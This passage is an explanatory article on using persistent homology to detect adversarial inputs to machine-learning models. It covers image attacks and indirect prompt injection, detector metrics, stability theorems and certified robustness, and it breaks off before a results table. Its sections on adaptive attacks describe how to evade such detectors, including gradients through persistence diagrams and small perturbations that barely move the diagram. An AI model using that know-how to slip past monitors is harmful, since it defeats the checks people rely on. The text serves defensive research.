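# Detecting adversarial inputs with persistent homology and machine learning

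## Adversarial inputs and the measurement of shape

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered or written to make a machine-learning model err or do what the attacker wants. The classic example is a photograph with computed noise too faint for a person to notice, which makes an image classifier put the picture in the wrong class. With language models, the attack can be a sentence hidden in a web page that the model reads on a user's behalf. A detector flags such inputs but does not have to correct the model's answer.

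Persistent homology is a method from topological data analysis, a field that measures the shape of data. This method records the scales at which connected components, loops and higher-dimensional holes appear and disappear. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (Chazal and Michel, 2017) dates the start of the field to papers on persistent homology from 2002 and 2005.

*Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017) looked for adversarial images in the connected components of the network graph that each image induces. *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) tested a related detector on four image datasets and three attacks. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025), Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues measured the internal activity of language models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. All three papers assume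 that whatever misleads a model also disturbs some measurable shape. The definition of an adversarial input doesn't guarantee this, and the 2017 method works only if clean and adversarial images rely on noticeably different parts of the network.

### The attacks

For images the standard definition is a short formula:

x' = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, δ is the perturbation that the attacker adds, and ε is the attacker's budget, which limits the size of δ. The attack succeeds if the model classifies x correctly but misclassifies x'. The double bars denote a norm, a measure of size, and the choice of norm determines which perturbations are allowed. Under the maximum norm, ε caps the change to any one pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets each brightness value move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Under the Euclidean norm,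 ε caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker may concentrate the whole perturbation in a few pixels.

Six attacks come up repeatedly in the experiments on detectors:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step. The attacker computes how the model's loss L (its measure of error) changes with each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by the full budget: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL).
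- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest δ that works. It minimises the size of δ plus a penalty that vanishes once the model errs.
- AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, and scores the model as beaten on an image if any of the four succeeds.
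- The Boundary attack needs only the model's final label. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small steps, staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary.
- Indirect prompt injection plants instructions in content that a language model retrieves, such as a document or an e-mail, in order to override what the user asked for.

FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner are white-box attacks, in which the attacker can compute gradients through the model. The Boundary attack is black-box because it uses only the model's outputs. AutoAttack combines three white-box methods with one black-box method. Indirect prompt injection does not fit the formula, because the attacker writes new text instead of adding a small δ within a budget.

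The size of δ also matters for detection. *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* predicts that its detector will work better as total distortion grows, and the same is plausible for most detectors of this family. If so, a Carlini-Wagner image, whose distortion is as small as the attacker could make it, should be harder to flag than a PGD image that uses all of a large distortion budget.

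### What a detector decides

A robust classifier must return the right label for both the original input x and its adversarial version x', whereas a detector only flags a suspected attack and leaves the label unchanged. The system can then refuse the input, ask for another one or refer it to a person. The classifier itself may remain as fragile as before. The drawback is that the detector sometimes holds up inputs from honest users.

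Most detectors compute a score and flag every input whose score passes a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that are flagged. Researchers often report the AUC instead, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. When attacks are rare, a detector with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. For example, a detector that catches 95% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5% has an AUC of 0.99 if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. On a service that receives a million clean inputs and 100 adversarial ones a day, it would catch 95 attacks and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 527 would be correct.

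Some detectors classify one input at a time, while a batch test classifies whether a set of inputs looks adversarial, without identifying which inputs are responsible. Fay and colleagues used a batch test in their main analysis. They drew subsamples of 4,096 internal activation vectors, one per prompt, and trained a classifier to distinguish subsamples of clean prompts from subsamples of attacked ones.

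Testing inputs in batches can reveal shifts that are too small to detect in a single input. If an attack shifts some measurement by a tenth of its standard deviation, that measurement barely separates single adversarial inputs from clean ones, with an AUC of about 0.53. The average over 4,096 independent inputs fluctuates 64 times less than a single measurement, so the same shift puts it 6.4 standard errors from the clean average, and almost any test would detect it. This assumes that every input in the batch is adversarial. If only one in a hundred is, the average shifts by just 0.064 standard errors, which is too small to detect. A perfect score on purely adversarial batches is therefore little evidence that a method would work on traffic in which attacks are rare, and it is not comparable with the accuracy of a method that classifies inputs one at a time.

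Detectors also differ in what opponent they have faced. The easiest trial uses attacks that take no account of the detector. It reveals whether ordinary attacks happen to leave a trace. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs with knowledge of the detector, aiming to fool the model and the detector together. If the detector assigns x' a score s(x'), such an attacker can look for the δ within budget that minimises

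−L(x + δ) + λ · s(x + δ)

where the first term rewards the model's error, the second punishes a suspicious score, and λ sets the balance between them. The first kind of trial cannot predict the outcome of the second, because in the first nobody was trying to remove the trace.

### Building a shape from points

A finite set of points is a scatter of separate dots, with no loops or other interesting shape of its own. Topological data analysis gives it a shape by joining points that lie close together into simplices. A 0-simplex is a point, a 1-simplex is an edge between two points, a 2-simplex is a filled triangle, a 3-simplex is a solid tetrahedron, and so on in higher dimensions. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that contains all the faces of each of its members, so a triangle can belong to it only if the triangle's three edges and three corners do too.

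The Vietoris-Rips complex is the usual construction for a cloud of points. For a chosen distance r, it joins every two points that are at most r apart and fills in every triangle, tetrahedron or higher simplex whose edges are all present. The construction requires only the pairwise distances, so it works as well for vectors with 4,096 coordinates as for points in the plane.

Papers define r differently. Chazal and Michel join points at distance at most r, the convention used here. *A roadmap for the computation of persistent homology* (Otter, Porter and colleagues, 2017) uses that rule in its introductory example, but its formal definition joins points at distance at most 2r, so that two points are joined when balls of radius r around them touch or overlap. This halves every scale in the output, so anyone comparing scales from two papers has to check which definition each uses.

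There is seldom a single good value of r, because a small r leaves the points disconnected and a large r joins them all into one solid piece. Persistent homology avoids the choice by using all values of r. As r grows, the complex gains simplices and never loses any, so each complex contains those for smaller r. Such a growing sequence of complexes, indexed by a threshold, is called a filtration.

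### Counting components and loops

Homology turns the counting of holes into linear algebra. In the version that Otter and colleagues present, the arithmetic is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0 and anything that occurs twice cancels. The boundary map ∂ₚ sends each p-simplex to the sum of its faces one dimension lower: an edge goes to its two endpoints and a triangle to its three edges. A sum of edges with boundary zero is a cycle, a path with no loose ends. Some cycles are only the rim of a filled patch, and those enclose no hole. Homology keeps the cycles and discounts the rims:

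Hₚ = kernel(∂ₚ) / image(∂ₚ₊₁)

The dimension of this space is the Betti number βₚ. It counts connected components for p = 0, loops for p = 1 and enclosed cavities for p = 2.

Four points at the corners of a unit square are enough to illustrate persistent homology. The sides have length 1 and the diagonals √2, about 1.414, so the complex changes only twice.

| Scale r | The complex contains | Components | Loops |
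|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ r < 1 | 4 points | 4 | 0 |
| 1 ≤ r < √2 | 4 points, 4 sides | 1 | 1 |
| r ≥ √2 | 4 points, 6 edges, 4 triangles, 1 tetrahedron | 1 | 0 |

Algebra gives the same counts as inspecting the picture. Let the corners be a, b, c and d in order. At r = 1 the boundaries of the four sides add up to (a + b) + (b + c) + (c + d) + (d + a), which is zero because every corner occurs twice. The four boundaries therefore span only three dimensions. Subtracting 3 from the number of corners gives 4 − 3 = 1 component, and subtracting 3 from the number of sides gives 4 − 3 = 1 independent cycle, which no triangle fills. At r = √2 there are six edges, so there are 6 − 3 = 3 independent cycles. The boundaries of the four triangles also span three dimensions, so the triangles fill all three cycles and the loop count drops to zero.

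Persistent homology follows each feature through the filtration, using the maps from each complex into the larger ones that contain it. It can therefore determine whether a loop at r = 1.1 is the same loop as one at r = 1.3, which counting loops at each scale cannot. A feature is born at the scale where it first appears. A component dies when it merges into another, and a loop dies when triangles fill it in. In the square, all four components are born at scale 0. Three of them die at scale 1, when the sides join the corners, and one never dies. One loop is born at 1 and dies at √2.

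A computer reaches the same result by adding the simplices one by one. As *Chromatic Topological Data Analysis* (2024) explains for a closely related construction, each new simplex either creates a feature of its own dimension or destroys one of the dimension below. The square has 15 simplices. The four points create four components, and three of the sides destroy three of them. The fourth side connects two points that are already in the same component, so it creates the loop. The two diagonals create two more loops, three of the triangles destroy the three loops, the last triangle creates a cavity, and the tetrahedron fills it. The diagonals, triangles and tetrahedron are all added at the same scale, √2, so the two extra loops and the cavity have lifetime zero, and the output omits them.

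The persistence diagram is the collection of all (birth, death) pairs, plotted as points in the plane. For the square, it contains (0, 1) three times and (0, ∞) once in H0, which records components, and (1, √2) once in H1, which records loops. A barcode shows the same pairs as intervals. The farther a point lies above the diagonal line birth = death, the longer its feature lasts. The total persistence of a diagram is the sum of its finite lifetimes, each raised to a chosen power. With power 1, the square has total persistence 3 in H0 and about 0.414 in H1.

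Three points never produce a loop in a Vietoris-Rips complex, because the triangle fills in as soon as its last edge appears. Four points can produce at most one, and *Curvature Sets Over Persistence Diagrams* (2021) proves that they do so exactly when a certain birth scale, computed from the six distances between them, is below a certain death scale. In a rectangle with sides 1 and 3, the loop appears at 3 and dies at √10, about 3.162. It lasts 0.162, compared with 0.414 for the unit square, even though the rectangle is three times as long.

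Otter and colleagues point to applications in which short and medium bars carry the information, and they warn that the common practice of reading long bars as structure and short bars as noise is not correct in general. An attack might leave the few longest bars unchanged but alter the number or typical length of the many short ones, and a detector that discards the short bars would miss it.

### What the components measure

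The H0 diagram can also be described without homology, using a minimum spanning tree. A spanning tree connects all the points by edges without forming a cycle, and a minimum spanning tree is one with the smallest possible total length. Kruskal's algorithm builds one greedily by going through the edges from shortest to longest and accepting each edge unless it would close a cycle with those already accepted.

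The Vietoris-Rips filtration also adds edges from shortest to longest. An edge that closes a cycle joins two points of the same component, so the number of components doesn't change. Any other edge joins two separate components, and one of them dies at a scale equal to the edge's length. The accepted edges and the deaths therefore correspond one to one. *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) states as a theorem that, for n points, the n − 1 finite H0 death scales are the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree. Every point is present from scale 0, so these death scales are also the lifetimes. *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) notes that they are half the edge lengths in the convention with balls of radius r.

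The square's four sides are tied in length, so any three of them form a minimum spanning tree. All four of these trees have edge lengths 1, 1 and 1. *TopoSteer* (2026) points out that, in general, tied distances can allow more than one minimum spanning tree, but every such tree has the same list of edge lengths.

Statisticians know those lengths as the merge heights of single-linkage clustering, which puts two points in the same cluster at scale r if a chain of hops, each no longer than r, connects them. Mémoli and Singhal (2019), in *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces*, work through an example with three points at distances 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Two points merge at 0.4 and the third joins them at 0.6. The edge of length 0.7 does not appear in H0 because all three points are already connected.

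A method that uses only H0 therefore measures clustering, since H0 records only the sorted lengths of n − 1 links between points. Four points in a row, one unit apart, have H0 deaths 1, 1 and 1, as do the corners of the square, and only H1 distinguishes the two. The rectangle with sides 1 and 3 has H0 deaths 1, 1 and 3, which correctly describe two close pairs of points far apart.

Such a detector can still be useful, since attacks may well change how activations cluster, but its results can be explained more simply. The average H0 death for n points is the total length of the minimum spanning tree divided by n − 1, so it doubles if all the distances double. It was the leading feature in every layer that Fay and colleagues examined in their main example, the language model Mistral 7B. Such a finding could reflect only that the points have spread out, so the baselines should include a simpler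 measure of spread.

### From a diagram to a classifier

Standard classifiers require every example to be a list of numbers of fixed length. The points in a persistence diagram have no particular order, and one diagram may have 40 points while the next has 400. Even the average of several diagrams is hard to define. However, one can directly measure how far apart two diagrams are.

The two usual distances begin by matching. Pair each point of diagram D with a point of diagram E, or with the nearest place on the diagonal, which amounts to treating the feature as one that came and went at once. Points of E without a partner also go to the diagonal. The cost of a pair, ‖a − b‖∞, is the larger of the difference in birth and the difference in death. The bottleneck distance is the worst single cost under the best possible matching m:

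d_B(D, E) = min over m of max ‖a − b‖∞

The Wasserstein distance of order p adds up the costs of all the pairs:

Wₚ(D, E) = (min over m of Σ ‖a − b‖∞ᵖ)^(1/p)

A feature of lifetime ℓ lies ℓ/2 from the diagonal, so the H1 diagram of the square is about 0.207 from an empty diagram.

The H0 diagram of the unit square has deaths at 1, 1 and 1. A rectangle with sides 1 and 1.2 has deaths at 1, 1 and 1.2, and a square with side 1.2 has all three deaths at 1.2. The bottleneck distance from the unit square is 0.2 for both shapes, because it measures only the largest discrepancy. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is 0.2 for the rectangle and 0.6 for the larger square. An attack that shifts thousands of components slightly will therefore change the Wasserstein distance far more than the bottleneck distance. The bottleneck distance has the simpler stability guarantee, which is that small movements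 of the data cause only small movements of the diagram.

The crudest way to feed a diagram to a classifier is to summarise it. Fay and colleagues reduce each barcode to 41 numbers, including means, medians, quartiles and standard deviations of the births, deaths and lifetimes, statistics of the ratio of birth to death, the number of bars, the total persistence and the persistent entropy. Persistent entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the lifetime of bar i divided by the sum of all lifetimes. Three bars of equal length give ln 3, about 1.10, while bars of length 1, 1 and 3 give 0.95, which is lower because one bar dominates. Such summaries discard a good deal of information, but a person can interpret them and can tell, for example, if the classifier relies on the number of loops.

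A persistence landscape turns each feature into a tent-shaped function that is zero at the feature's birth and death and rises halfway between them to half its lifetime. The first landscape is the highest value among the tents at each scale, the second is the second-highest, and so on. The square's loop gives a single tent from 1 to 1.414 with a peak height of 0.207. Chazal and Michel observe that different diagrams always give different landscapes, so formally the conversion loses no information. In practice, a computer samples the landscapes at a fixed grid of scales, and the samples form the list that the classifier takes as input.

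Kernels take a third route. A kernel is a function that returns the similarity of two objects, and some classifiers, notably support vector machines, can learn from a table of similarities without ever holding a list of features. The obvious candidate would be the exponential of minus a Wasserstein distance. It can fail a technical condition, positive definiteness, that these classifiers rely on. The sliced Wasserstein kernel meets the condition by replacing the matching in the plane with many matchings on lines. First, add to each diagram the diagonal projections of the other's points, so that both have the same number. Then choose a direction, project all the points onto a line in that direction, sort each set and add up the gaps between partners of equal rank. Averaging over directions gives a distance SW, and the kernel is

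k(D, E) = exp(−SW(D, E) / 2σ²)

with σ controlling how fast similarity falls off. Sorting on a line is also much cheaper than finding the best matching in the plane.

### The pipeline

A complete detector carries out these steps in order, and the designer's choice at each step can matter as much as the topology.

1. Choose a representation. The object can be the image's own pixels, a cloud in which each input of a batch contributes one activation vector, or an activation graph, which has the network's neurons as nodes and covers a single input. Fay and colleagues also turn one input into a cloud in the plane, with one point for each neuron and the neuron's activation in two layers as its coordinates. This step fixes whether the verdict will concern one input or a batch. For point clouds it also includes the choice of distance, which Chazal and Michel single out as potentially critical.

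2. Build a filtration. Point clouds usually get the Vietoris-Rips construction. In a weighted graph, edges enter in order of weight. For a grey-scale image, Otter and colleagues describe a construction from squares instead of triangles: each pixel becomes a vertex and enters at its brightness value, and edges and squares follow once all their corners are in. The scales in the diagram are then grey levels, and a dark blob on a light ground is a component.

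3. Compute the diagram. H0 needs only a minimum spanning tree. Loops need triangles, and the numbers grow quickly: 4,096 points have about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion triples. The standard algorithm takes time that grows, in the worst case, with the cube of the number of simplices. Researchers therefore work with subsamples and specialised software, and rarely go beyond H1.

4. Vectorise, by summary statistics, landscapes or a kernel. The component that never dies has an infinite lifetime, and most methods drop it here.

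5. Decide. A classifier can learn from labelled clean and adversarial examples, or a statistical test can compare a new batch with a clean reference set. Either way the designer sets the threshold on clean data kept apart from the training set, so that the false-positive rate is an estimate and not a hope. A classifier that has learned from PGD images alone may have learned the habits of PGD, and only a trial on attacks absent from its training can rule that out.

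## What the mathematics guarantees and what it leaves open

Theorems guarantee several properties of this pipeline for any dataset. The best known is stability, which limits how far a persistence diagram can move when the data change slightly. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues, 2025) describes the emphasis on such results as perhaps the key difference between persistent homology and other geometric methods in deep learning. An attacker's perturbation is also a small change to the data, so stability can help the attacker by limiting how much the diagram changes.

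### The stability theorem

The original theorem concerns two functions f and g that assign a threshold to every point of the same space. For an image, f could be the brightness of each pixel before an attack and g the brightness afterwards. Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved that

d_B(D(f), D(g)) ≤ ‖f − g‖∞

where D(f) and D(g) are the two persistence diagrams, d_B is the bottleneck distance, and the right-hand side is the largest difference between f and g at any one point. Their paper, whose journal version appeared in 2007, requires a space made of finitely many simplices and continuous functions whose homology changes at finitely many thresholds. For filtrations of a finite simplicial complex, the kind that a computer handles, Carrière, Ike and colleagues (2026), in *Persistence-based topological optimization*, state the same inequality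 without further conditions.

The core of the proof uses η, the largest difference between f and g. Everything in the filtration of f at threshold t is in the filtration of g by t + η, and everything in the filtration of g at t + η is in the filtration of f by t + 2η. A hole that exists in f at t and still exists at t + 2η must therefore exist in g at t + η. Features that last longer than 2η cannot disappear, but shorter ones can, and new short ones can appear anywhere. Cohen-Steiner and colleagues need further steps to match the features one to one.

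When the pixels of a grey-scale image enter in order of brightness, any attack within a budget of 8/255 under the maximum norm changes the threshold at which each pixel enters by at most 8 grey levels. The persistence diagram therefore also moves by at most 8 levels, and every blob or ring that lasts for more than 16 levels survives. These limits also hold for harmless noise of the same size.

The version for point clouds compares distances instead of functions. If no pairwise distance changes by more than η, the bottleneck distance between the two Vietoris-Rips diagrams is at most η, because a simplex enters the complex when its longest edge does and so enters at most η earlier or later than before. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, credit this result to an earlier paper by Chazal and several co-authors, and extend it to many infinite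 spaces. Similarly, if an activation graph keeps the same vertices and edges and no edge weight changes by more than η, no matched birth or death changes by more than η.

The theorem can be checked on a unit square whose corner at (1, 1) moves to (1.2, 1.2) while the other three stay fixed. The two sides that meet at this corner grow from 1 to 1.217, and the diagonal from the opposite corner grows from 1.414 to 1.697. The largest change in any distance is 0.283, so by the theorem the diagram can move by at most that much.

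| | Before | After | Bottleneck distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0 deaths | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1.217 | 0.217 |
| H1 loop (birth, death) | (1, 1.414) | (1.217, 1.414) | 0.207 |

The diagram moves by 0.217, well within the bound. The H1 entry is slightly smaller than the change in the loop's birth because matching both loops to the diagram's diagonal gives a smaller distance than matching them to each other. Lengthening one of the square's diagonals by 0.283 does not affect the result, because the loop dies as soon as the other diagonal, still 1.414 long, enters.

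In other cases the diagram moves by the full amount the inequality allows. If two points at distance 1 move to distance 1.1, their only finite H0 bar lengthens by exactly 0.1. Chazal and colleagues note that the inequality is tight, so no smaller bound holds in general.

The theorem also covers clouds of different sizes, because it allows one point to correspond to several. Adding a new point at distance s from an existing one moves the diagram by at most s, so a distant outlier can move it a long way. Suppose a cloud has 4,095 points whose H0 deaths are all 1, and a new point is added at distance 10 from its nearest neighbour. The bottleneck distance between the old and new diagrams is 5, because the new bar is best matched to the diagonal, but the average H0 death rises only from 1 to about 1.002. Whether a batch test responds to a single odd input therefore depends heavily on how the designer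 turns the diagram into numbers.

### What stability means for a detector

The theorem's bound depends on how much the representation from which the detector computes the diagram changes. The attacker's budget directly limits that change when the detector uses raw pixels, but not when it uses internal activations, because the network transforms the pixels before the detector forms the point cloud.

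The missing quantity is the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the attacker moves every input by at most ε, each activation vector moves by at most Lε. The distance between any two activation vectors then changes by at most 2Lε, and so the diagram moves by at most 2Lε. This bound is valid, but Agerberg and colleagues observe that L is typically very large for deep networks and difficult to compute or control. Ten layers that each stretch distances by up to a factor of 3 could together stretch them by a factor of 59,049. A perturbation of size 0.1 might then move an activation vector by almost 6,000 units or by hardly anything, and only an experiment on the particular network can show which.

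The theorem implies that an attack that barely moves the representation also barely changes the persistence diagram, so an attacker should aim for small movements. Suppose a classifier gives its two leading classes scores of 2.00 and 1.98, and a detector treats the vectors of class scores as its point cloud. Lowering the first score and raising the second by slightly more than 0.01 each reverses the decision and moves the vector by about 0.014. Even if the attacker does this to every input in the batch, no pairwise distance changes by more than about 0.03, and neither does the diagram. Two batches of ordinary images would probably differ by more than that. An attack that pushes the scores far past the decision boundary is much easier to notice, but an attacker doesn't need to push that far.

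Detection can still be possible when the bottleneck distance is small, because many small shifts can add up. If every pairwise distance among 4,096 points grows by 0.001, each of the 4,095 finite H0 bars grows by 0.001 and the total persistence with power 1 grows by about 4.1. For the same reason, the Wasserstein stability bound in Carrière and colleagues' 2026 survey contains a constant that depends on the number of points.

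Counts of features can jump even when the function changes only slightly. Cohen-Steiner and colleagues illustrate this with two functions that lie close together, one with four critical values and the other with many. The extra features all appear near the diagonal of the persistence diagram, where they have little effect on the bottleneck distance.

The smallest example for point clouds is a rhombus whose sides and shorter diagonal all have length 1. The diagonal enters at the same scale as the sides, so there is no loop. If the shorter diagonal is stretched to 1.001, a loop appears at scale 1 and dies at 1.001. The number of H1 bars goes from zero to one, while the bottleneck distance between the two H1 diagrams is 0.0005.

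Fay and colleagues' classifier uses 41 summary numbers computed from each barcode, including the number of bars. The stability of the diagram does not extend to this count, because a tiny change in position can add a bar. This sensitivity could help a detector if attacks reliably create or destroy many short features, but it could also cause false alarms, because ordinary noise does the same. An attacker may also find the count easy to manipulate.

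### What a diagram leaves out

Different datasets can have the same persistence diagram. Carrière and colleagues point out in the survey that a Vietoris-Rips filtration depends only on pairwise distances, so rotating, shifting or mirroring a point cloud leaves its diagram unchanged. These changes usually do affect a classifier's output. For example, rotating all the activation vectors in a layer would normally ruin the network's predictions.

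A persistence diagram does not even retain all the distances between points. For example, points on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 4 form two pairs, while points at 0, 1, 2 and 4 form a group of three and one point farther away. The gaps between neighbours are 1, 2, 1 in the first set and 1, 1, 2 in the second, so both have H0 deaths at 1, 1 and 2. Points on a line never form a loop, so the sets have no other features to tell them apart, and no detector that uses only these diagrams can distinguish them.

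A batch test can even miss an attack that makes every prediction wrong. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs, and an attacker perturbs the images in a batch so that each cat image swaps activation vectors with a dog image. All the predictions are now wrong, but the point cloud is the same set as before, so its diagram has not changed. An exact swap is unrealistic, but stability also limits the effect of an approximate one. If every vector lands within ρ of its target, the diagram moves by at most 2ρ. Any other test that ignores which image produced which vector would also miss this attack.

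Some constructions lose less information. The survey mentions sweeping across a shape in every direction and recording the filtration for each. Together, these filtrations completely determine a shape in two or three dimensions. A detector that computes one diagram from one filtration has no such guarantee.

A diagram computed from activations is a function of those activations, so any detector that uses the diagram is also a detector that uses the activations. The best possible detector on the activations is therefore at least as good as the best possible detector on the diagram. Carrière and colleagues write in the survey that topological features often complement traditional ones, but that comparison can only be with other summaries of the data. The diagram may still help in practice, because a designer with few labelled attacks and a simple classifier may build a better detector from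 41 relevant numbers than from 4,096 raw coordinates.

Whether that happens varies from task to task. In *Optimizing persistent homology based functions*, Carrière, Chazal and colleagues (2020) trained random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees, to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. They trained one version on the raw pixels and another on persistence landscapes computed from H0 after a sweep across the image in a chosen direction. In the 16 pairs listed in the main text, the raw pixels gave accuracies of 98.9% to 100%. The topological features gave 61.3% to 99.4% with a random direction and 96.8% to 99.3% with an optimised one. Accuracy was higher with the raw pixels in every pair. The experiment was meant to test the optimisation rather than to outperform raw pixels, and telling digits apart is a different task from detecting attacks. Even so, the result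 is a good reason to compare any topological detector with a classifier trained on the same raw representation.

### Gradients through a diagram

The standard algorithm for persistent homology sorts the simplices, breaks ties more or less arbitrarily and then pairs them. These steps do not appear to be differentiable. An attacker can minimise a detector's score much more easily with a gradient, so it would help defenders if computing the topology blocked one.

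Each birth in a persistence diagram is the threshold at which one simplex enters the filtration, and each death is the threshold at which another enters. As long as the order of the simplices stays the same, so do the pairs. Carrière and colleagues (2020) therefore describe the diagram as a reordering of the list of thresholds. While the order is constant, every coordinate of the diagram equals one of the thresholds, so each partial derivative with respect to the thresholds is either 1 or 0.

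In a Vietoris-Rips complex, the threshold of a simplex is the length of its longest edge. Every finite birth or death coordinate, except a birth at zero, is therefore the distance between two particular points, and its gradient is easy to compute.

If the earlier square's corner c moves from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1.1), the longest side runs from c to the neighbouring corner d at (0, 1). This side has length 1.204, so the loop is born at 1.204. It dies at 1.414, when the shorter diagonal enters, giving it a lifetime of 0.210. Moving c directly away from d by 0.01 raises the birth by 0.01 and shortens the lifetime by the same amount. A move of 0.21 in that direction removes the loop. An attacker who wanted to erase this feature could use the gradient of the lifetime to find the direction without a search.

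The formula fails where two distances are equal, because a tiny movement there can change which edge determines a birth or death. This creates a kink, like that of the absolute value at zero. The original square has many such ties, but they are rare in general. The clouds with equal distances form a set of lower dimension, which a cloud of randomly placed points almost certainly avoids. The survey derives the same conclusion from the stability theorem, which bounds the change in the diagram by a fixed multiple of the change in the cloud. Any function with such a bound is differentiable except on a set of volume zero.

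Standard software can therefore differentiate persistence diagrams automatically. In 2020, Carrière and colleagues implemented the diagram as a reindexing step in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library. They also proved that gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps converges to a critical point under mild conditions. In one demonstration, they moved random points in the unit square to enlarge the loops. When they removed the penalty that kept the points inside the square, the optimiser expanded the whole cloud of points. In an attack, the limit on how much the attacker can change the input prevents such unlimited expansion.

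In practice, an attacker who targets one loop in a cloud of 4,096 points gets a gradient for at most four of them, because the loop's lifetime depends on only two edges. A critical point also may not be a good attack. According to the 2026 survey, researchers have known basic methods for computing these gradients since 2016, but the methods behaved erratically in experiments. The survey describes some remedies that use subsamples of the cloud and others that extend the movement of a few points to a smooth deformation of the space around them. The survey comes with an open-source library.

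The time needed to compute persistent homology does not guarantee security. The defender has to compute a diagram for every input or batch, so a usable detector needs diagrams that are reasonably fast to compute. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can compute each diagram with the same amount of computation, and may be willing to do so a thousand times for one successful attack. Parts of a detector without useful gradients, such as a count of bars or a random forest, also give limited protection, because the attacker can replace them with a smooth approximation during the attack or use methods that need only the detector's decision.

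### From robust detection to robust classification

An attacker could use gradients to get past a given detector. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, asked more generally what would follow if somebody built a detector that no small perturbation could beat. His answer applies to any method that evaluates inputs one at a time, including topological methods.

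Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system that returns either a label or a rejection. The system is robust at distance ε on an input x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered input within ε of x. The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything.

From such a system he constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered input x', the new classifier works as follows:

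1. Run the original system on x'. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x', search all inputs within ε/2 of x' for one that it accepts, and output the label of that one.
3. If there is none, guess.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Suppose x' lies within ε/2 of the clean input x. The search always finds an input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x' and the system accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x' and therefore within ε of x. The original system is robust at that distance and has accepted the input, so the label it gives that input must be correct.

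Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. He also proves a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, although the detector may reject clean inputs on which the classifier was not robust.

For a neural network, the search in step 2 is an intractable optimisation problem, so nobody could run the resulting classifier. Tramèr argues that the result still matters. The construction needs no additional training data, and the evidence he cites suggests that data limits the robustness of classifiers more than computing power does. At the time, nobody knew how to use unlimited computing time to make a classifier more robust. A claim of robust detection at ε therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim of robust classification at ε/2. This is an argument about plausibility, and a method that did use extra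 computing time to improve robustness would weaken it.

The comparison is easy to apply if a paper reports error rates at a fixed threshold. The system's total error is at most the sum of the false-positive rate, the share of attacks that the detector misses, and the classifier's error on clean inputs. If each is 5% at a budget of 8/255, the system is robust on at least 85% of inputs, which implies a classifier with 85% robust accuracy at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, that would have beaten the best 2021 result at that distance without additional data, which Tramèr put at about 79%. An AUC alone is not enough for this calculation, and Tramèr left out papers that reported nothing else.

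He applied the test to 14 published detectors, none of them based on persistent homology. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, while the best classifier at half that distance reached 30%. The main reason was that most of the researchers had tested only fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, and had reported the results as general robustness. When the results came with proofs, detection and classification matched closely. The best certified classifier he considered reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

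The theorem does not cover detectors that catch only known attacks, though these may still be worth having. Batch tests do not fit the definition, because they return no verdict on a single input. The theorem also helps little with prompt injection, where the attacker can write new text and need not stay within a small distance of an original input. Tramèr notes a similar difficulty with adversarial patches, which are stickers that alter one region of an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size violates the triangle inequality.

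### Certified topological representations

A certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter a model's decision on a given input. Agerberg and colleagues built a classifier, the Stable Rank Network, that provides certificates for persistence diagrams. Its design ensures that no step stretches distances by more than a known factor.

The first step turns the H1 diagram into a list. In the version used for the main results, the list contains half the lifetime of each loop, from longest to shortest. When two diagrams are compared, no entry differs by more than the bottleneck distance between them. The second step is a neural network. Instead of a weighted sum, each neuron computes the largest difference between its inputs and a set of stored values, then adds a constant. Neither a single neuron of this kind nor a network of them can amplify a change in its inputs.

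To compute the certificate, let K be the factor for the whole system and M the margin, the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. If the diagram moves by ε, each score changes by at most Kε, so the margin shrinks by at most 2Kε. The decision therefore cannot change if ε is less than M/(2K). With K = 1 and a margin of 0.6, the decision holds for any movement below 0.3.

Agerberg and colleagues tested the network on ORBIT5K, a set of 5,000 synthetic point clouds. Each cloud has 1,000 points in the unit square, generated by a simple formula with one of five parameter values, and the task is to recover that value. For comparison, they attacked PersLay, an ordinary neural network for persistence diagrams. They adapted the Carlini-Wagner method, which changes the diagram as little as possible while raising the classifier's loss. The first row below gives the accuracy that the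 certificate guarantees, and the second gives PersLay's accuracy after the attack. They multiplied all diagram coordinates by 1,000, and the bottleneck distances are on that scale.

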